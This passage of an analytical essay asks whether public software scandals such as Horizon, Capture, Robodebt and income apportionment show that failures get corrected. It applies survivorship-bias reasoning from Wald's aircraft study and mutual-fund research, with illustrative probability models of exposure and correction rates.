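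Beach wrote that there were "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the assertion of a Robodebt. He described the suffering as "immeasurable and ongoing" and said that no sum of money could be adequate. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, took part in the litigation. Under the new settlement, people close to someone who died can claim for a psychiatric illness if the death contributed to the illness and the debt materially contributed to the death. The 2021 settlement had no such provision, so the new one improves redress, but it cannot undo the deaths.

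### Recoverable for the society and for the victim

The grades below follow from this evidence as it stood in late 2026.

| Meaning of "corrected" | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Practice stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions reversed | Mostly | Almost entirely, for debts based on averaging |
| Victims compensated | Largely, after long delays | Partly, with most of the new money still to come |
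| People held to account | Not yet | Findings against two officials, no prosecutions |
| Cause removed | Unproven | Averaging gone, wider causes disputed |
| Losses beyond reversal | Deaths, years in prison | Deaths, lasting illness |

If a failure counts as corrected once the practice stops, both Horizon and Robodebt pass, Horizon by 2013. That standard is too weak to support the claim that failures are recoverable, because a system would also pass if its owner retired it without anyone discovering the fault. If reversal is also required, Robodebt passes from about 2021 and Horizon only from 2024, with gaps. If full compensation is required too, neither passes yet. Any rate of correction calculated from a list of scandals therefore depends on the standard used.

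A failure is recoverable for a society if its institutions survive, find the fault, undo most of the wrong decisions and can still deal with the next failure. It is recoverable for a victim if that person ends up roughly where they would have been without the failure. Britain and Australia have met most of the standard for a society. The Business and Trade Committee puts Horizon's cost at about £2 billion, which the British state can afford. The New Daily puts Robodebt's cost at more than A$2.4 billion, although that figure seems to include the withdrawn debts, which the government was never owed.

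How far victims have recovered varies from person to person. Someone who paid a small Robodebt, got it back with compensation and suffered no lasting harm has probably recovered. A sub-postmaster who went to prison and later received several hundred thousand pounds has recovered in part. The thirteen people in the Inquiry's finding have not recovered at all, and neither has anyone who died before their wrongful conviction was overturned.

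The optimistic reading usually depends only on the society recovering. An optimist can accept that many victims were never made whole and still argue that the country found its mistake and carried on. This is a fair reply to someone who cites the deaths as proof that nothing was corrected, but it doesn't show that the harm was acceptable, because the people harmed had no say in the risk and could not be given another chance. The society's recovery also depended on there being enough people the failure hadn't harmed. Judges, journalists and taxpayers who had lost nothing to Horizon or Robodebt could establish the facts and pay for the damage.

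## The selection effect and what it does to the record

In all four scandals described so far, the authorities eventually stopped the faulty practice and reversed many of the decisions it had produced. Whether we can expect the same of other failures depends on what is missing from the record and why. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, in which the missing cases were aircraft.

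### Wald's aircraft

Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which did mathematical work for the American military. Around 1943, he studied how likely a plane was to survive a hit from enemy fire. People could count the holes only in planes that came back, because they couldn't inspect those that had gone down.

In the popular story, the military wanted to put armour where returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told it to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not returned. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the story's more dramatic parts. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Wald's, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes, and that Wald's methods accounted for the planes that never came back.

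Those methods survive in technical memoranda that came out in 1980, 30 years after Wald's death. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) gives an example in which 400 planes go into combat and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes and that each hit is equally dangerous, however many came before it.

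Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit. A plane that takes two hits then returns with probability q², so the 20 planes that came back with two hits must be what remains of 20/q² planes. The same reasoning applies to every other number of hits. Since 320 of the 400 planes took no hits, the totals must add up to the other 80:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the plane down. Someone who looked only at the 60 damaged planes on the airfield would see that all 60 had survived.

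Wald could solve this equation because the air force knew how many planes it had sent. Nobody knows how many faulty systems public institutions have put into use, so there is no equivalent of the 400 for scandals.

To work out which parts of a plane were vulnerable, the military also had to know where hits would land if they did no damage. Suppose every hole in the returning planes is in the front half. Perhaps the enemy never hits the back half, or perhaps every plane hit there is lost. Wald pointed out that the returning planes fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the military could estimate the distribution of harmless hits from the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets.

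In another of his examples, also with invented data, the engines made up about 25 per cent of the area exposed to enemy cannon but took only 14 per cent of the cannon hits found on returning planes. From that shortfall he estimated that a cannon hit on the engine destroyed the plane 53 per cent of the time.

Survivorship bias arises only when cases are missing for a reason connected with the outcome under study. If a fire at the airfield had destroyed the records of 50 planes at random, the remaining records would still have given a fair picture. Known scandals are a biased sample of long-running failures if institutions correct hidden failures less often than exposed ones.

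### Closed mutual funds

Finance researchers met the same problem when they tried to measure the performance of mutual funds. Many commercial databases listed only funds still operating, and funds often close because they have done badly.

In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues assembled a much fuller list of 2,071 American share funds that operated at some point between 1962 and 1995. By the end of 1995, 725 had disappeared. These had performed about 4 per cent a year worse than the survivors, so leaving them out made the average fund look better than it was. This exaggerated average performance by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about one point a year in samples longer than 15 years.

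The difference comes from what makes funds close. If a fund closed whenever it had one bad year, the annual bias would be the same in long and short samples. In practice, a fund's survival seems to depend on several years of results, which typically makes the bias grow with the length of the sample. To correct for missing funds, researchers therefore need to know why funds disappear as well as how many have gone. For scandals, they would need to know what exposes a failure, which varies a great deal across the four cases.

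Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, dealt with the problem by listing every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and following each one, including those that later merged. Someone could have done the same for government software by listing every system in use in 1999 and checking each one 20 years later, although that would have been much harder than looking up a fund's returns.

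Carhart and colleagues could not find return data for 53 of the funds that disappeared, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source. Small software failures are probably hard to find for a similar reason.

### Other ways the record can mislead

A writer who wants to show that failures get corrected may pick Horizon and Robodebt because they ended in court victories and refunds. This selects cases by their outcome, which the writer could avoid by including scandals in which the authorities did nothing. But failures that nobody has found would still be missing.

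Publicity bias affects failures that outsiders have already exposed. Suppose outsiders expose 20 failures and the authorities correct 12 of them. If the press widely reports ten of the corrected failures but only two of the other eight, newspaper readers will know of 12 failures, ten of them corrected. The apparent correction rate is 83 per cent, but the true rate among exposed failures is 60 per cent. The press could also favour uncorrected failures, because an unresolved injustice gives journalists more to write about.

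Publicity can also lead to correction. Parliament annulled the Horizon convictions only months after the television drama about them. Failures that attract less attention may be corrected less often as a result, even after someone exposes them.

Delay leaves recent failures out of the record. If institutions launched one faulty system a year and outsiders always exposed each one after exactly 20 years, 20 of the 40 failures would still be hidden after 40 years, although all would eventually come out. Real delays can be longer. Capture, an accounting program that the Post Office used before Horizon, reached some branches from 1992. According to Computer Weekly's *Late evidence in Post Office Capture investigation could not be reviewed*, an MP raised the injustices it had caused in January 2024, after former users saw the television drama and came forward.

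Publicity bias, delay and unexposed failures all affect the record of software scandals. A researcher can reduce publicity bias by searching court judgments and audit reports as well as newspapers, and can reduce the effect of delay by studying only systems launched decades ago, but neither step would reveal an old failure that nobody exposed.

### The share of failures that get corrected

The size of the distortion depends on two rates. The exposure rate, d, is the share of long-running failures that outsiders expose. The correction rate, c, is the share of exposed failures that the authorities correct. If nobody corrects failures that stay hidden, the share of all long-running failures that get corrected is d × c.

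If outsiders expose 50 of 100 long-running failures and the authorities correct 45 of those 50, someone who knows only about the exposed failures sees a correction rate of 90 per cent. The true rate for all 100 is 45 per cent. In the table, c stays at 0.9 and d varies.

| Exposure rate (d) | Correction rate among known scandals | Share of all long-running failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
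| 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1/10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The middle column stays the same because the share of failures that outsiders expose doesn't affect what happens to those failures afterwards. Applying the correction rate for known scandals to all long-running failures overstates the share corrected by a factor of 1/d, so if outsiders expose one failure in ten, the estimate is ten times too high. If authorities correct 90 per cent of the failures that outsiders expose (c = 0.9), they correct most long-running failures only when outsiders expose more than about 56 per cent of them.

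The 0.9 is illustrative, and the true value of c depends on the standard of correction used. Publicity bias may also distort c, since most people learn of failures from the press. The model uses a single value for d, although severe or conspicuous failures may be easier to expose than others. If so, d is an average over failures with very different chances of coming to light.

### What a run of corrected scandals can establish

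An optimist might expect a longer list of corrected scandals to strengthen the case that failures are recoverable. Suppose a country's authorities corrected all six of its known scandals. Someone wants to know whether outsiders there expose 90 per cent of long-running failures or only 20 per cent, and at first thinks the two equally likely.

If c is 0.9 and each scandal's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that the authorities correct all six is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, whether d is 0.9 or 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the initial odds by the ratio of the probabilities under the two values of d. That ratio is one, so the odds stay even. Yet the authorities correct 81 per cent of all long-running failures if d is 0.9 and 18 per cent if d is 0.2. Sixty corrected scandals would also leave the odds unchanged, because the two probabilities would still be equal.

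The number of scandals doesn't show which exposure rate is right either, unless someone knows the total number of long-running failures, as Wald knew the number of planes. If there had been about 30 failures, six known scandals would point to the lower exposure rate. That total would have to come from outside the list of scandals, for example from audits of systems that nobody had complained about.

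A run of corrected scandals is still good evidence about what happens after exposure. If the authorities corrected only half of exposed failures, the chance of six corrections out of six would be 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent. The same run is 34 times as likely if they corrected 90 per cent. An optimist can therefore claim, from the record alone, that authorities usually correct the failures outsiders expose.

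The calculation assumes that c is the same whether exposure is common or rare. An optimist can reasonably object that a country with a free press, independent courts and a strong legal-aid system may be good at both finding failures and correcting them. Suppose every country is either vigilant, with exposure and correction rates of 0.9, or negligent, with an exposure rate of 0.2 and a correction rate of 0.5. Six corrections out of six are then 34 times as likely in a vigilant country as in a negligent one, which makes the record strong evidence that most failures are exposed.

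But the two rates might also be linked in the opposite way. Where exposure is very difficult, perhaps failures come to light only when there is overwhelming proof, which authorities find hard to ignore. Horizon was somewhat like this, given how many defects the claimants' expert had identified. Suppose one country exposes 20 per cent of its failures and corrects 95 per cent of those, while another exposes 90 per cent and corrects 70 per cent. Six corrections in six exposed failures would then be about six times as likely in the country that exposes fewer of its failures (0.95⁶ = 0.74 against 0.7⁶ = 0.12).

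The same six scandals can therefore support opposite conclusions about hidden failures, depending on how one thinks exposure and correction are related. An optimist would need evidence of how they are related, ideally from countries where someone has estimated the rates of both.

### Faults fixed before they became scandals

Research on mutual funds has also found a bias in the opposite direction. CFA Institute (2013) summarises a study of this "reverse survivorship bias". Investors abandon a fund after poor returns, even when its managers are skilful but unlucky. The fund's record then ends at a low point, before better luck can offset the bad, so the managers look worse than they were. One estimate put the effect at 0.43 percentage points. A researcher who includes every closed fund can therefore judge fund managers too harshly.

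The record of software scandals also leaves out errors that were fixed early. When an official notices a wrong formula during testing, or a programmer repairs a bug in the first month, there is usually no lawsuit or newspaper story. Unlike the absence of hidden failures, the absence of these early repairs makes institutions look worse than they are.

Let q now stand for the share of all faults that institutions fix early, before they become long-running failures. The rest, 1 − q, become long-running, and the authorities correct d × c of those. The share of all faults that are eventually put right is then:

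q + (1 − q) × d × c

Suppose there are 150 faults, and that q is 0.8, d is 1/3 and c is 0.9.

| What happens to the fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed early | 120 |
| Runs for years, then exposed and corrected | 9 |
| Runs for years, then exposed but not corrected | 1 |
| Runs for years and never exposed | 20 |

Institutions corrected 129 of the 150 faults, or 86 per cent, but only nine of the 30 that became long-running failures, or 30 per cent. A newspaper reader sees ten scandals, nine of them corrected, and may conclude that the correction rate is 90 per cent. That is slightly too high for faults in general and three times the actual rate for long-running failures.

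If institutions fixed 95 per cent of faults early, with d and c unchanged, they would correct 96.5 per cent of all faults, more than the 90 per cent seen in the scandals. With these values of d and c, the known scandals understate the overall correction rate when institutions fix more than six in seven faults early. They still overstate the correction rate for long-running failures threefold.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the reference class, the group of cases that a claim is about. A minister who wants to know whether a new fault will probably be fixed should count early repairs. Early repairs are irrelevant to someone whose benefit office has been defending a wrong calculation for five years, because that fault was not repaired early. The optimistic reading concerns long-running failures, so early repairs are not evidence for it.

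The overall rate is also easy to inflate. Every large program has many trivial faults, and counting each corrected typing error as a recovery would bring q close to one without making anyone safer. An overall rate means little without a definition of what counts as a fault.

### A study of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study supported by the foundation Carnegie UK, examined why governments stop using automated systems. The team identified 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled: 33 in North America, 21 in the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. They found these by asking researchers and campaign groups for examples and by searching press reports, government documents and websites by keyword. They accept that the list may be incomplete. They also prepared 12 detailed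 case studies, including ones on Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS.

The sample included only systems that had been paused or cancelled, so it cannot show how often governments cancel faulty systems, and Redden and colleagues do not claim that it does. Its 61 systems might be most of the faulty systems in those countries or a tiny fraction of them.

The sample also cannot show what causes a cancellation. Critical media investigations played a part in 24 of the 61 cases (39 per cent). To tell whether they make cancellation more likely, one would also need to know how often the press investigated systems that stayed in use. If that figure were also 39 per cent, press attention would make no apparent difference.

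Some of the cancellations didn't correct a failure. Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into full use. Officials stopped another nine after a pilot or test and three while still developing or investigating them. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, although Redden and colleagues note that police in some of those places may already have tried the technology.

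Early repairs usually go unrecorded, but some are visible because officials stopped a system after a pilot or during development. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside researchers to review PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, and their findings helped persuade the state not to adopt it. Such cases show that q is above zero, but they can't show how large it is, because most early repairs are probably much less public than an independent review of police software.

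Redden and colleagues found that governments rarely publish where they use automated systems, and that the public often learned of a system only from press coverage. They recommend public registers, which Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had. A register would give researchers a list made before anyone knew how each case would end, like the one Elton and colleagues had for mutual funds, though it would not identify the faulty systems.

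### Failures that end without exposure

The formula d × c assumes that nobody corrects a failure that stays hidden. The cancelled-systems study gives some reason to doubt this. Officials' or politicians' own concerns about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, more than any other factor. Of the 31 systems that had been in full use, 14 ended without any recorded media investigation. But these cases often had several causes, and all of them left enough public evidence for the researchers to find them. They show that institutions sometimes stop a system without pressure from the press, but not that institutions also reverse its past decisions.

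Many faulty systems go out of use because newer ones replace them. The Post Office replaced Capture with Horizon in 1999, which ended any false shortfalls Capture had been producing but did not refund sub-postmasters who had already paid or overturn existing convictions. According to the UK government's *Capture victims to receive redress*, the government only later recognised that the program could have created shortfalls. The Independent reports that the consultancy Kroll found a "high capacity" for errors in Capture to go undetected, partly because sub-postmasters had to install the fixes themselves.

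Income apportionment, another practice at Australia's welfare agencies, separate from Robodebt, ended in a similar way. It sometimes put people's wages in the wrong fortnight when officials worked out their benefits. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Media Release Income Apportionment Public Statement*, the agencies misapplied the law this way from at least 2003 until 7 December 2020, when the law changed. They told the Ombudsman about the problem only in February 2023, after a tribunal had sent some debts back for recalculation. By then they had paused about 13,000 debt reviews, and another 87,000 files were potentially affected.

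In December 2023, Ombudsman Anderson reported in *Accountability in Action* (2023) on how the agencies were dealing with the past errors. Three years after the practice ended, the agencies still could not say how many people it had affected, according to AAP's *Ombudsman seeks action over welfare management*. The change in the law had stopped the unlawful calculations more than two years before the Ombudsman heard of them, but it had not reversed any already made.

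To include quiet correction in the model, let r be the share of hidden failures that institutions correct on their own, by both stopping the practice and reversing its decisions. The share of all long-running failures corrected is then d × c + (1 − d) × r. If d is 1/3 and c is 0.9, that share is 0.30 when r is zero, 0.37 when r is 0.1 and 0.63 when r is 0.5. The correction rate among known scandals matches the rate among all long-running failures only if r equals c, which would mean that institutions correct failures just as often when nobody outside has found them.

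An institution is unlikely to correct a large failure in secret. If no one has caught it, it has less reason to pay refunds or admit that it was wrong. Reversing thousands of decisions would also be difficult to hide, because the institution would have to write to the victims, and those letters could give journalists and lawyers the proof they needed. Even a voluntary correction would therefore probably expose the failure.

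Small errors are different because they can be corrected without publicity. A benefit office that finds it has underpaid 40 people can add the missing money to their next payment with a one-line explanation. For failures of that size, r could be fairly high, and d × c would then understate how many get corrected.

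## Failures found only because a scandal prompted a search

By the end of 2019 the Post Office had lost in the High Court over Horizon, and the Australian government had conceded that Robodebt was unlawful. A list of known software failures at the two bodies would have had one entry for each and missed at least two others. Hardly anyone was questioning the convictions of sub-postmasters from the years of Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Australia's welfare agencies were still using income apportionment, which could put a person's wages in the wrong benefit fortnight. Both failures have since become public, so they show part of what was still hidden in 2019. Another case, from the system that penalises Australian job seekers, began only after Robodebt had ended.

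### Capture

Capture ran on a stand-alone computer in the branch and replaced paper accounts. Flinders, a reporter at Computer Weekly, cites an estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 users. According to Newsio, the consultancy Kroll found that 13.5 per cent of branches may have used Capture, and sub-postmasters told Kroll that their managers had pressed them to use it.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send them to the appeal courts. Its account of Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley, closely resembles Jo Hamilton's experience of Horizon. About a year after Capture arrived, Aujla began to see discrepancies he could not explain. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew too large, the Post Office helpline advised him to roll them over to the next week, and the total rose each time he did. In the autumn of 1996,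 auditors put the loss at £10,000. A jury convicted him of theft, he spent four months in prison, and after his release he paid the Post Office the £10,000 in instalments.

Stephen Marston, in Bury, trusted the software and spent about £23,000 of his savings covering the shortfalls. He then inflated the cash figures in his weekly reports to make the accounts balance. He pleaded guilty on advice that this might keep him out of prison. The CCRC says he believed for a long time that he must have made a mistake, and he never appealed.

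Patricia Owen challenged the software. In 1997 her solicitors commissioned a report from a computing consultancy, MFC Partnership, which identified several faults in Capture that a user would not necessarily notice. A jury still convicted her of theft in 1998, and she died in 2003. The report then went unnoticed until Sky News journalists found it in 2025, according to Channel 103, which quotes the phrase "absurd gibberish" for what Capture could produce. An expert had documented Capture's faults 12 years before Computer Weekly published its first story about Horizon, but other sub-postmasters could not use the report because they did not know it existed.

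The Horizon scandal led directly to the discovery of Capture's faults when the television drama about it brought former Capture users forward in January 2024. The High Court's ruling on Horizon and nearly two years of public inquiry hearings had not done so, even though Capture came from the same institution and its victims had done the same job. Within months, The Independent reports, one law firm was advising more than 70 people who had had unexplained losses in the 1990s.

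The government brought in Kroll to investigate. Kroll's *Report of the independent investigation into Capture accounting software* (2024) found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could have created shortfalls. Kroll also found that the Post Office's investigators had not been considering bugs at the time, but it drew no conclusion about whether any particular conviction was safe. In December 2024 the UK government accepted the findings "entirely" in its *Government response to the independent investigation into the Capture Accounting Software*. By the end of September 2026 a redress scheme had paid Capture users more than £9 million.

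### The appeals and the older systems

Parliament annulled the Horizon convictions in bulk, but people convicted in the Capture years must go through the CCRC one by one. The CCRC refers a case if there is a real possibility that the court will quash the conviction. It referred Owen's case in October 2025, Marston's in March 2026 and Aujla's that November. It also referred the case of Gareth Snow, whose prosecution relied on evidence from APT, a separate payment terminal system.

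The Post Office decided to contest the first three of these appeals. Flinders reports in *Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support* that the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January 2026 that legislation should overturn all the Capture convictions. In a letter that May, Railton (2026) wrote that the Post Office had to either concede or oppose each appeal, and that it would concede any case that depended on Capture. In the cases it had examined, he said, it was unclear how far the prosecution had relied on Capture, and there seemed to be other evidence of guilt. He added that Capture was very different from Horizon and that no court had yet examined it.

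Hodges (2026), chair of the government's Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, replied in *Post Office Objections to Appeals Against Convictions* that the Post Office had caused the original injustice and had a "blatant" conflict of interest, and that the court could find help elsewhere if it needed any.

Railton has a point about the individual cases, because Kroll's finding concerns what the software could do, not what happened in a given branch. But most of the records that might show what happened belonged to the Post Office, which often can't find them. In May 2026 the judges set a timetable for the appeals. Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing* reports that the presiding judge thought the full hearing unlikely before 2027. Until then, the claim that Capture led to wrongful convictions rests on the CCRC's view that the appeals could succeed.

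By November 2026 the CCRC had received 40 applications about convictions from before Horizon. It had referred four and turned down 21, and 12 were still under review. Two applicants had withdrawn, and one case turned out to involve Horizon. A refusal may mean that no computer was to blame or that too little paperwork survives to show that one was, and the totals do not separate these cases.

Some of the applications concern convictions older than Capture. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Amanda Pearce, then the CCRC's interim chief executive, said branches had used several other systems in those years. She had no information that any of them was flawed, apart from the payment terminals, but she was alert to the possibility. She warned that a law limited to Capture might leave Parliament debating another system a year or so later. On 21 October 2026, after a recommendation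 from the same committee, the government announced an independent investigation into the other software the Post Office had used before Horizon. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says the evidence will inform "any future considerations", which is not a promise of redress.

### Income apportionment

Income apportionment arose because employers' pay periods and benefit fortnights often began on different days, and many payslips gave only a total. When Australian officials reviewed someone's benefit, they divided the total evenly over the days of the pay period and counted each day's share in the benefit fortnight that included that day. But the law generally required them to count the money in the fortnight in which the person had "first earned, derived or received" it. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* attributes the practice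 to a genuine misunderstanding of that law.

Klapdor, in *Miscalculation*, a briefing by Australia's Parliamentary Library, takes a hypothetical casual worker on benefit over 28 days. Those days make up two benefit fortnights, but they overlap with three of the employer's pay fortnights. On the earnings the worker reported, the benefit for the whole period comes to A$526.50. Apportioning the pay gives A$463.80. An official who reviewed the case would have raised a debt for the difference:

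526.50 − 463.80 = A$62.70

That is about 12 per cent of the benefit the worker had received.

The method could also favour the recipient. Take the simplified benefit rule from the Robodebt example, in which a person can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar, and set the full benefit at A$500. Suppose a two-week pay period straddles two benefit fortnights, one week in each, and the person did all the work in the second week. If they earned A$1,400, they were entitled to A$500 for the first fortnight and nothing for the second. Apportionment puts A$700 of earnings in each fortnight, which reduces the benefit to A$200 for each and creates a false debt of A$100. If they earned only A$400, they were entitled to A$500 for the first fortnight and A$350 for the second, or A$850 in total. Apportionment gives A$450 for each, or A$900 in total, so it misses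 A$50 of overpayment.

Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, examined a sample of 970 old debts and found that apportionment had probably affected around 63 per cent. Of the debts it recalculated, about two-thirds fell and a third rose, and the median change was less than A$100. Klapdor notes that only a small proportion of the affected debts could still be recalculated.

Most of the errors were small, but there were many of them. Klapdor gives a figure of 5.3 million potentially affected debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion in total. The Department of Social Services' figures are slightly higher, at about 5.5 million debts, 3 million people and A$4.4 billion. If the 63 per cent holds for all 5.5 million debts, the method affected around 3.5 million of them. The A$4.4 billion is the full value of the debts, so the amount officials miscalculated must be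 far smaller.

Even these counts leave people out. The department excluded the debts of people who have died, and its database goes back only to debts on file in 1993. The Ombudsman had dated the unlawful practice from 2003, but officials later traced it to at least 1991 and could not establish when or why it began.

The practice ended in December 2020 because Parliament had simplified how people reported income, for reasons unrelated to the error. Senators had begun asking about the use of payslips in October 2020. Between February and April 2021, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected apportionment in several cases and accepted it in others, and the department sought outside legal advice. The public learned that the method was unlawful only when the Ombudsman published a statement in August 2023.

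Robodebt may well have led to this discovery. The senators' questions came less than a year after the government's concession, and both practices spread pay over the wrong fortnights. But Klapdor traces the discovery to the Senate hearing and the tribunal's decisions, and the order of events alone doesn't prove that Robodebt prompted the hearing or the decisions.

If Robodebt did help, it took a long time. Klapdor thinks officials probably used apportionment to calculate many of the Robodebt-era debts that were based on payslips rather than tax data. They include the kind of debt that the judge in the 2021 class action considered hard to challenge because the income figures were accurate, but accurate figures could still be assigned to the wrong fortnights. By then, Robodebt had attracted years of press coverage, a Senate inquiry and a class action, and the public still didn't know that a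 different unlawful method had probably been used to calculate some of the debts that still stood.

### Making the old debts lawful

Paying everyone back correctly was no longer possible. The average affected debt was 19 years old, and people had fully repaid 97 per cent of the debts. In July 2025 the Federal Court accepted the department's method for recalculating debts, but officials could not apply it to millions of files without the payslips. The department compared options including waiving every affected debt, recalculating them all and validating the practice retrospectively.

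Retrospective validation means that Parliament passes a law making the old calculations lawful from the date officials made them. People can then no longer challenge a debt on the ground that the method was unlawful. In August 2025 the government announced legislation that would bring "legal clarity" to the historical practice and let people with affected debts from 2003 to 2020 apply for a payment of up to A$600.

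There is a case for this, since recalculation would have raised about a third of the debts and A$600 is well above the median change. But such a law leaves the original decisions standing, so the failure has been exposed and stopped but not corrected. The payment is redress, and only people who apply receive it. To apply, many would have to remember a debt they repaid two decades ago.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

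Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs to receive their benefit. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has recorded when they fail to do so. Someone who keeps failing without a reasonable excuse loses one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself, after which they must wait four weeks to claim again.

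Until 2022 the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the benefit of anyone who reached that stage. An amendment that April made this optional, so the decision-maker had to consider the person's circumstances first. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had developed the amendment, but the computer system went on cancelling benefits automatically. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful. They had affected 964 people by July 2024, when the head of the department paused them. Another 45 people lost their benefits automatically after that, under a related provision.

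The agencies' own quality checks had failed to catch the mismatch between the law and the system. Officials eventually identified it, but the Ombudsman criticised their delay in pausing the cancellations. They did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. In early December the Australian Council of Social Service, which had called for Robodebt's suspension eight years earlier, separately raised the same concern.

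Robodebt most clearly influenced what happened after the error was found. The Ombudsman gave the Royal Commission's warnings about removing people from automated decisions as one reason for investigating. It is less certain that those warnings also led officials to find the error. The employment department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) promised to compensate people harmed by the unlawful cancellations and to put human decision-makers into the process. It also said that reductions and cancellations would stay paused until the department could show that they were lawful.

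The table compares how long each failure went on before the public heard of it.

| Failure | In use | Public from | Start to publicity | Part played by an earlier scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 1992 to 1999 | January 2024 | About 32 years | Direct |
| Income apportionment | At least 1991 to December 2020 | August 2023 | About 32 years or more | Plausible |
| Unlawful benefit cancellations | 2022 to 2024 | Late 2024 | Under 3 years | Clear in the response, uncertain in the discovery |

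### A lower bound, and why it can't be scaled up

Capture and income apportionment prove that some failures were still hidden in 2019, which until now was only an assumption behind the survivorship objection. At that date the Post Office and the Australian welfare agencies had at least four long-running failures, past or ongoing, and outsiders had exposed two of them. Half of those four had been exposed, but the share would be lower if other failures are still hidden and higher if the count leaves out any exposed ones. APT might be a fifth case, but so far the only evidence against it is one referral.

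The number of failures found in these searches is only a lower bound on the total. It can rise as more are found, but it doesn't measure how many remain undiscovered, because the failures counted, like those in the original scandals, are only the ones that came to light.

Failures found this way also come from institutions that were already under suspicion. Suppose a country has 200 public bodies and scandals lead to searches at ten of them. The searches uncover a further failure at five, and these are the only ones known for certain. Applying that rate of 50 per cent to the other 190 bodies would give an estimate of 95 more failures. But a scandal may be a sign of an unusually bad institution, and if the rate elsewhere is only 10 per cent, there are 19. The estimate could also be too low, because the searches may have missed failures at the ten bodies, and some of the other 190 may have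 avoided a scandal because they are better at suppressing complaints.

The rate is even harder to estimate because inquiries that find no fault in an old system get little coverage. The faults people hear about may therefore come from a few inquiries or from many. Suspicion can also lead people to blame software wrongly. A sub-postmaster whose assistant was stealing in 1996, for example, might now sincerely blame Capture. The lower bound should therefore count faults that an investigation has established, not applications to the CCRC.

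### Whether scandals make exposure more likely

An optimist can read the same cases as good news. Two failures that looked permanently hidden in 2019 have since been exposed. The government believed the Capture victims less than a year after they spoke up, whereas Alan Bates won in court 19 years after reporting his first Horizon shortfall. The benefit cancellations came to light within three years although they affected only about a thousand people, compared with hundreds of thousands for Robodebt. If each scandal makes the next failure easier to find, a list of past scandals understates how well societies will do in future.

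This argument has some merit, and the Capture case is hard to explain otherwise. But exposure after 30 years allows less correction than exposure after three, because many of the people and records needed are gone. Pearce told MPs that about a third of the CCRC's pre-Horizon applications came from families of people who had died, and that in another third the sub-postmaster was over 70. Some applicants could no longer remember which system they had used. The Post Office's list of convictions from the 1990s was incomplete, and some entries gave a branch but no name. Papers sometimes turned up months after the Post Office had said there were none. In May 2026 Simon Edgecombe, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1983 in a case that involved no computer, asked for permission to appeal. The judges refused because no paper evidence survived to support him.

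Suppose, in the earlier model, that outsiders expose a third of failures promptly and the authorities correct 90 per cent of those, or 30 per cent of all failures. Searches prompted by scandals then expose another third, but so late that the authorities can correct only 30 per cent of them. The share of failures exposed doubles, but the share corrected rises only from 30 to 40 per cent. If the second group had been exposed as promptly as the first, the share corrected would have risen to 60 per cent.

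A scandal over one system also doesn't seem to bring much scrutiny to others on its own. The Australian benefit cancellations began more than two years after the government conceded that Robodebt was unlawful, and they continued for about a year after the Royal Commission reported. In Britain, Capture, the program that Horizon replaced, came under scrutiny more than four years after Horizon's failures were exposed.

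## Estimating undetected failures from audits and sudden scrutiny

The searches that followed Horizon and Robodebt took place at institutions already under suspicion, so the rate of failures found there may not apply to other public bodies. Auditors could avoid this problem by examining systems chosen at random. Researchers who cannot do this can look for an event that put some organisations under heavy scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, then compare the failures found there with those found at other organisations.

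Suppose a government runs 400 systems for paying benefits and issuing licences, and the public knows of long-running failures in 12. Auditors pick 40 of the 400 at random, examine each one thoroughly and find a long-running failure in six. That rate of 15 per cent suggests about 60 faulty systems among the 400, and an exposure rate, d, of 12/60, or 20 per cent. Because the sample is only 40, the true share of faulty systems could plausibly be between 6 and 30 per cent, which puts the exposure rate between about 10 and 50 per cent. The audit would still rule out an exposure rate of 90 per cent, which corrected scandals alone could not do, however many there were.

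### Arthur Andersen's former clients

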